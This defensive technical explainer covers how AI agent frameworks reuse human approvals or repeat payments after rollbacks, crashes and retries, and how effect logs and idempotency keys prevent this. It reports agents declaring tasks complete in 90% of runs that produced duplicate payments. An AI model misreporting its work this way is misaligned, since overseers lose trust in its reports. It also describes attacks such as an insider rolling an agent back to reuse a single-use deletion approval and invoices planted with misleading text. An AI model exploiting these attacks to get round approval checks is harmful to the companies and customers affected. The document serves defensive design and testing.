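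Kodathala and colleagues found this weakness in five frameworks in their October 2026 audit: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. Each framework used an approval only once as long as the run moved forward. When the researchers rolled back the run's state and resumed it, the approved call ran again. They attribute this to the approvals having no one-time value or expiry of their own, so only the run's state records whether an approval has been used.

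Agno versions 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 executed a call twice after an ordinary repeat as well as after a rollback. Version 3.1.3 executed it only once after an ordinary repeat, but still twice after a rollback. Only the approval features for CrewAI's tool calls and AutoGen's code passed the whole test, which they did by asking for approval again for every call.

An insider can deliberately roll an agent back to reuse an approval. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data after a legal request. A manager approves, the agent receives a single-use token, and it deletes the data. The employee then rolls the agent back to just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it, so the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

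The researchers tested this with a simulated approval service, Claude Code and an open-weight model. When the service checked only the token's signature, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. The rollback restored the agent's copy of the token but didn't change the service's list, so the token was still listed as used. Two attempts are too few to estimate how often such an attack would work.

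Tying the token to one customer would also have stopped the second deletion, but it wouldn't stop the invoice from being paid twice. A repeated payment has the same vendor, amount and account as the first, and after a rollback it can have the same run and call identifiers too. Its digest therefore matches Keller's approval, and only a record of used approvals can show that the program has already used this one.

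The latest-version record rejects an old checkpoint that someone has slipped back into storage, but it accepts the new, valid checkpoint that an authorized rollback creates. It therefore can't prevent an approval from being reused after a rollback either. The record that an approval has been used must be in a database that no rollback of the run can change.

The record that an approval has been used can also be deleted. LangChain's hosted service has a setting that makes a new run replace the one in progress, and LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent* explains that the service deletes the first run from its database completely. A record of use stored with that run would be deleted too.

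### Restoring the approval database itself

Even a separate database can lose its record of a used approval if someone restores it from a backup. *ACRFence* cites a reported fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. The token had been valid when Vault made the snapshot, so the restored database contained it without any record of its use.

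A company can prepare for this by keeping a recovery number for its approval database somewhere the backup doesn't cover. Each approval record contains the number that was current when Keller answered. After restoring the database, an administrator raises the number before any worker restarts. Workers reject approvals with an older number, so each pending payment needs a new decision. Before asking Keller again, the program should compare the restored records with the bank's, because some of those payments may already have gone out.

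The payment service can keep a second record. In one mode, ASU gives the agent a short-lived token for the approved action, and the service that performs the action checks that nobody has used the token before. The approval could then work twice only if the company lost both records.

A service that checks expiry can delete a token from its list of used tokens shortly after the token expires, leaving a small margin for clock errors. If it deletes the entry earlier, the token works again. The company should keep the full approval record longer, so that an auditor can match each payment to the decision that authorized it.

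### A test for each event

These tests need a test bank that records every request. Its duplicate-payment detection should be off, because it could hide that the program used one approval twice.

1. **Repeated delivery.** Send Keller's answer five times with the same identifier. Send some copies before the payment finishes, some afterwards and one after restarting the server. The bank should receive one request, and no copy should create a new decision. Then send the same identifier with the opposite answer, which the server should reject.
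2. **Concurrent resumes.** Make the test bank take two seconds to reply, and have 16 workers resume the run at the same moment. Repeat this ten times, including some trials with workers on two machines. Each trial should produce one bank request, and the other 15 workers should stop before contacting the bank. A bank that replies instantly can hide the fault if the workers arrive slightly apart.
3. **Second answer.** Approve the payment and refuse it before a worker claims the approval. The bank should receive nothing. In another run, refuse after the claim, and check that Keller learns whether the payment has gone out. Finally, approve again with a new identifier after the payment, and then try to change the amount to $4,000. Neither should produce another payment under the old approval.
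4. **Revived approval.** Complete the payment, return the run to the moment just after Keller's answer, and resume it. Then restore the whole state store from a backup made at that moment and try again. The bank should still have only one request. Last, restore the approval database from the same backup and follow the recovery procedure. The program should refuse the old approval and report the payment that the bank already has.

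## Performing the approved action without repeating or losing it

One worker has claimed Keller's approval and now has to pay Harlow Print. The payment happens at the bank, but the record of it is kept in the company's database. No single transaction covers both steps, so a crash between them may leave the company's records out of step with the bank's.

### Two orders, two errors

Suppose the program pays first and records the payment afterwards. The bank accepts the $4,200 at 09:00:12 on Monday, and the server crashes before the program writes its next checkpoint. After the restart, the newest checkpoint shows an approved, unpaid invoice. If nothing else stops the program, it pays again, and Harlow Print receives $8,400.

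If the program writes "paid" in the checkpoint and then crashes before it contacts the bank, it moves on to the next step after the restart. Harlow Print receives nothing, and the agent may even write to say the money is on its way. Claiming the approval before paying carries the same risk.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows both ways, recording the action before performing it and performing it before recording it. They forced a failure between the two steps, resumed from the latest checkpoint, and counted the cases in which the agent repeated an effect or skipped one that had never happened.

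| Outside action | Workflows | Failed, action first | Failed, record first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Messages | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing resources | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 | 93 |

Every test included a failure at the worst moment, so these are not everyday failure rates. If a server crashes at random once a month and the gap lasts two seconds, a crash will interrupt about one payment in 1.3 million during the gap. But lost replies from the bank may be more common than crashes, and an attacker can sometimes choose when a failure happens.

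The same researchers demonstrated this with a LangGraph workflow that paid an invoice and fetched the receipt in a single step. The payment went through, but the receipt service, which an attacker controlled, returned an error. The step failed, LangGraph resumed from the checkpoint before it, and the workflow paid again under the same approval. Fetching the receipt in a separate step would have let LangGraph save the payment's result first. The workflow could still have failed between making the payment and saving the result, so it also needed an idempotency key that stayed the same on the second attempt.

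### What the bank does with a key

With an idempotency key, the bank can recognize a repeated request, and only the bank knows for certain which payments it has made. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose standard rules for services on the web:

| Request | Service's response | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| New key | Perform the request | The bank pays $4,200 |
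| Same key and request, after the first has finished | Respond as for the completed request | The program learns that the payment went through |
| Same key and request, while the first is running | Return error 409 | The program waits |
| Same key, different request | Return error 422 | The bank refuses a changed amount or account |

The rules are still a draft, and services handle retries differently. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the first version of the payment company's interface saves the first response and returns it to every retry, even if it was a server error. A program using that version could therefore keep retrying and receive the same error each time. The second version instead tries to complete failed work.

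Services also expire idempotency keys. Revolut's *Open Banking API* keeps a key valid for 24 hours, and Lead Bank, a US bank, for 48. Stripe may remove a key after 24 hours, and then treats a request that reuses it as new. Plane, a payroll company, may expire keys after 30 days.

The key's time limit starts when the program first sends it, so a key created on Friday and first sent on Monday loses no time over the weekend. But suppose Keller had approved the payment on Friday at 17:05 and the bank's reply had been lost. By Monday at 09:00, almost 64 hours later, the key would have expired at both Revolut and Lead Bank, and a retry could pay the invoice again. The program should therefore save the time of the first attempt and stop relying on the key once the service's limit has passed.

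### Why a restored agent defeats the key

A key prevents a duplicate only if the repeated request contains the same key. Ordinary software can save the key and reuse it, but in many agents the model writes the whole request, including the key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that transfers $500 to Bob with a random key and then crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model writes the request again with a new key. The bank finds no match, so Bob receives $1,000 in total, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

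They tested this with Claude Code, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for repeated identifiers. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 without one did. This shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but 10 trials with one model can't establish how often other agents would repeat a payment.

Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent this. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. But small rounding differences in the processors' arithmetic can change which word that is. The model may then write a different identifier, or reword a payment note, causing the bank to reject the old key.

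The researchers also collected reports of problems with repeated or reversed actions in 12 agent frameworks and products. Users reported that CrewAI sent emails again, that Claude Code repeated a tool call after approval, and that retries in n8n, a workflow tool, charged customers more than once. None of the 12 ensured that each outside action ran only once. The reports don't show how often these problems occur, and some concern other faults, such as an undo function in Cursor that reversed other agents' work.

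Models handle keys much better while the first attempt is still in their conversation. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails, with faults in six simulated services. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault. Agents repeated a request that was still in progress with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. Duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from two retries with a new key. An agent can create a new key just by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

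Even then, small changes in the prompt's wording can affect which key a model uses. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and showed it a second, invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. A company can avoid this problem by never showing keys to the model.

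### Fixing the request before the pause

The program should prepare the payment on Friday, so that nothing has to be written again on Monday:

1. **Build the request and key.** Before notifying Keller, the program turns the action descriptor into the exact request that the bank will receive and creates a random key for it.
2. **Store both outside the model's reach.** They belong with the approval record, where neither the agent nor a rollback can change them.
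3. **Send the stored request.** On Monday, the program writes "sending" and the time in an effect log, commits that entry, and sends the request with its key. Only the access token is new.
4. **Record the outcome.** The program writes the bank's answer and confirmation number in the log before it updates the conversation and the checkpoint.
5. **Query before retrying.** If the bank's answer is missing or unclear, the program finds out what happened to the first request before it sends another.

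An effect log is a lasting record of each action the agent takes on an outside system, from preparation to outcome. If someone rolls the run back and the model proposes paying invoice 2291 again, the program finds the earlier payment in the log and returns the stored confirmation number without contacting the bank.

The program should claim the approval and write "sending" in the same transaction. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave the approval used with no record of an attempt. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a similar fault in a service that receives requests. The service saved an event in one transaction and marked the key as finished in another, and any error between them released the key. According to the paper's analysis of the code, a retry could then record the same call twice. Saving the event and marking the key in one transaction prevents this.

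Some designs calculate the key instead of storing it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the agent, the type of action, the request's contents and a block of time. That key changes if the model rewords the request or the retry falls in the next block. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses only the fields the developer selects, so rewording elsewhere in the request doesn't change the key. But if those fields were the supplier and the amount, two genuine bills for $4,200 on the same day would have the same key, and one would go unpaid. A stored random key has neither problem. It is also hard to guess. Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses a key may be able to fetch another client's stored response.

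Banks can provide a further check. Under UK Open Banking, a customer authorizes a payment consent before the program submits the payment. According to Santander, the bank must reject a payment whose details differ from the consent. This catches a changed amount or account even if the program's own comparison fails.

### When the outcome is unknown

The last entry in the effect log determines what the program does after a crash:

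| Last entry | What may have happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | The program has sent nothing | Claim the approval and send the request |
| Sending | The bank may have paid, refused or not received the request, or may still be processing it | Query the bank |
| Paid | The payment went through | Return the confirmation number and continue |
| Refused | The bank rejected the payment | Tell the clerk and give the bank's reason |

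Mansoor and colleagues use a check that returns one of three answers. "True" means the intended effect exists, so the program continues. "False" means it doesn't, so the program may retry. "Unknown" means the program should wait and check again. The check has to cover the whole effect. For the invoice, it should look for $4,200 paid to the account ending in 0417 with reference 2291, because Harlow Print may have received another payment that morning. When the retries run out, their procedure reports a failure. For a payment, it should report "unknown" instead, because an agent that reads "failed" may propose the payment again.

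But "no payment found" may mean only that the bank hasn't finished. Liu and colleagues give a stricter rule for when a retry is justified:

AdmitRetry = ProtectedReplay ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W* [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

ProtectedReplay is true if the retry is the same request with the same key, and the service still guarantees that it won't act twice. *W* contains every situation that fits what the program has observed. Without a valid key, the program may retry only if the first attempt ended (Terminal) and had no effect (EffectFree) in every situation in *W*. A statement from the bank that it rejected the request meets this condition, but an empty search result doesn't.

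Li measured how much this distinction matters. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate when most services accepted no keys.

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service performed it, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service performed it but reported an error | 8% |
| The service was still working and finished later | 56% |
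| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models usually checked before they retried, which worked when the effect was already visible but not when the request was still in progress. Even a better model can't solve this by checking more carefully. Suppose the service either has lost the request and will never perform it, or will perform it after a delay *δ*. Until the effect becomes visible, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task within time *T* when the request is lost must send it again, so it will create a duplicate when the request is only delayed, whenever *δ* > *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the delay before a completed action shows up in a search.

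If the service guarantees a maximum processing time, the program can wait that long plus *λ*, then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the correct result in 99% of Li's runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting up to an hour raised the figure to only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. Runs that used keys for every action reached 94% in 1.5 minutes. After a 64-hour pause, another hour hardly matters, but the company needs to know the bank's maximum processing time.

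The agent's own report is poor evidence of the outcome. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. Keller's confirmation should therefore come from the effect log. The program's messages to the model also shouldn't overstate what the program can do. When a protective layer included a notice that it would verify before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help less often, and its duplicate rate for requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%.

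A test bank can reproduce these cases by dropping its reply after paying, finishing a payment 90 seconds late, and receiving the same request twice. In each case, it should make exactly one payment, and the log should end with "paid". In another test, the bank should delete the key before the program retries. The program should then stop and refer the case to a person, even if its search finds no payment.

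### Services without keys

Not every service accepts idempotency keys. Open Banking UK's *Open Banking Read-Write API Profile* says that idempotency is difficult to implement consistently and uses it "sparingly", so a developer has to check whether each operation supports it.

Without a key, it helps to make the action safe to repeat. Setting an invoice's status to "filed" twice has the same result as setting it once, while adding a line to a list twice creates two lines. In Li's tests, the strongest models never caused a duplicate with actions that were safe to repeat.

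Payments rarely work that way. The program should include the invoice number as a reference so that it can search for the payment later. It should also turn off automatic retries in the software that contacts the bank, because these happen before the agent or the effect log can intervene. In Li's runs, such retries reduced the share with a correct result from 72% to 50%.

A search function can also give false confidence. When a service had no way to look up past actions, the strongest models asked a person in 87% of the runs where the first request had taken or would take effect, and 13% ended with a duplicate. When the service had a search function but no keys, the models relied on the search results, and 28% to 31% ended with a duplicate. If the bank has neither keys nor a known time limit, the program should stop after one unclear answer.

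### Undoing an effect or stopping for a person

If Harlow Print does receive $8,400, the company can ask for $4,200 back or deduct it from the next bill. This is compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. Database researchers developed the idea in the saga, a long transaction divided into smaller ones, each paired with an operation that undoes it.

The developer should choose the compensating operation in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that an existing system for agents has a model choose both the operation and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. For the invoice, the refund request should contain the second payment's confirmation number from the effect log, because a request to return "the latest payment to Harlow Print" could reverse the wrong payment. The refund is also an effect, so it needs its own log entry, key and approval.

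Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, distinguish compensation from exact restoration, which has three conditions. The program must have a full record of the earlier state, it must be able to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A payment fails the second because the supplier has to cooperate. An email fails the third because deleting it doesn't make its reader forget it.

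Even a private file can be hard to restore safely. In experiments, restoring an old copy erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. A program should restore a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, or merge the two versions and stop if they conflict.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 115 in the irreversible class. These are draft ratings, made with AI assistance. When one of the authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The company should therefore classify its own tools, with their actual arguments in mind:

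| Action in the invoice run | If the agent repeats it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the invoice as filed | Nothing changes | Continue |
| Pay Harlow Print | The supplier has too much money | Ask for a refund or credit |
| Email Harlow Print | The supplier gets two messages | Send a correction if the second is misleading |
| Send a file with other suppliers' data | More people may have seen it | Nothing can undo the disclosure |

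*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly divides actions into those that a company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. If the outcome of an action in that group is unclear, the run should also stop until a person has investigated.

That person needs the stored request, the time of each attempt and everything the bank returned. The screen should offer two ways forward. If the payment exists, the person enters its confirmation number and the run continues. If the bank confirms that it rejected the request and won't process it later, the program may send the request again. The screen should not have a button that simply retries. The person in Li's simulation could see the true outcome of every failed request, but an employee who looks at a bank statement may have the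 same out-of-date information as the program.

### Having a model compare new calls with the log

A fixed request is harder to arrange for a general-purpose agent that uses hundreds of tools. *ACRFence* proposes a system of the same name for this case. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs each irreversible call, with its arguments and its branch of the run. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. It is meant to ignore details that normally change, such as identifiers and times, and to compare those that express intent, such as the amount and recipient. The system then does one of three things:

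- If the new call means the same as the old one, the system returns the recorded response and doesn't execute the call again. This is a replay.
- If the meaning differs, the system blocks the call, shows the earlier entry and requires someone to start a new branch explicitly.
- If the call reuses a credential that the agent has already spent, the system tells the agent before the call goes out.

This approach needs no changes to the agent framework and no list of important fields for each tool. It also lets a user deliberately go back and try something else. But Zheng and colleagues did not implement it, so their experiments demonstrate the problem without testing this solution. They note that the comparing model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could mislead it.

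For payments, both kinds of misjudgment cost money. Suppose Harlow Print sends a second invoice for $4,200. If the model treats the new payment as a repeat, the system returns the old confirmation number and the agent reports success, but the second invoice stays unpaid. If the model treats a repeated payment to "Harlow Print Ltd." as new, the system blocks it, but an employee who sees two different names may start a new branch and pay twice. An invoice might also contain text intended to make two payments look different.

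The design also depends on the log having a response to return. If the bank pays but its reply gets lost, the log has no result to replay, so the system would still have to query the bank.

For `pay_invoice`, ordinary code can compare the vendor, invoice number, amount and account exactly, and the bank can check the key. A model that compares calls is more useful for tools whose important fields nobody has identified yet. Even there, the model should be able to block a call or refer it to a person, but its judgment that a call is new shouldn't be enough to send it.
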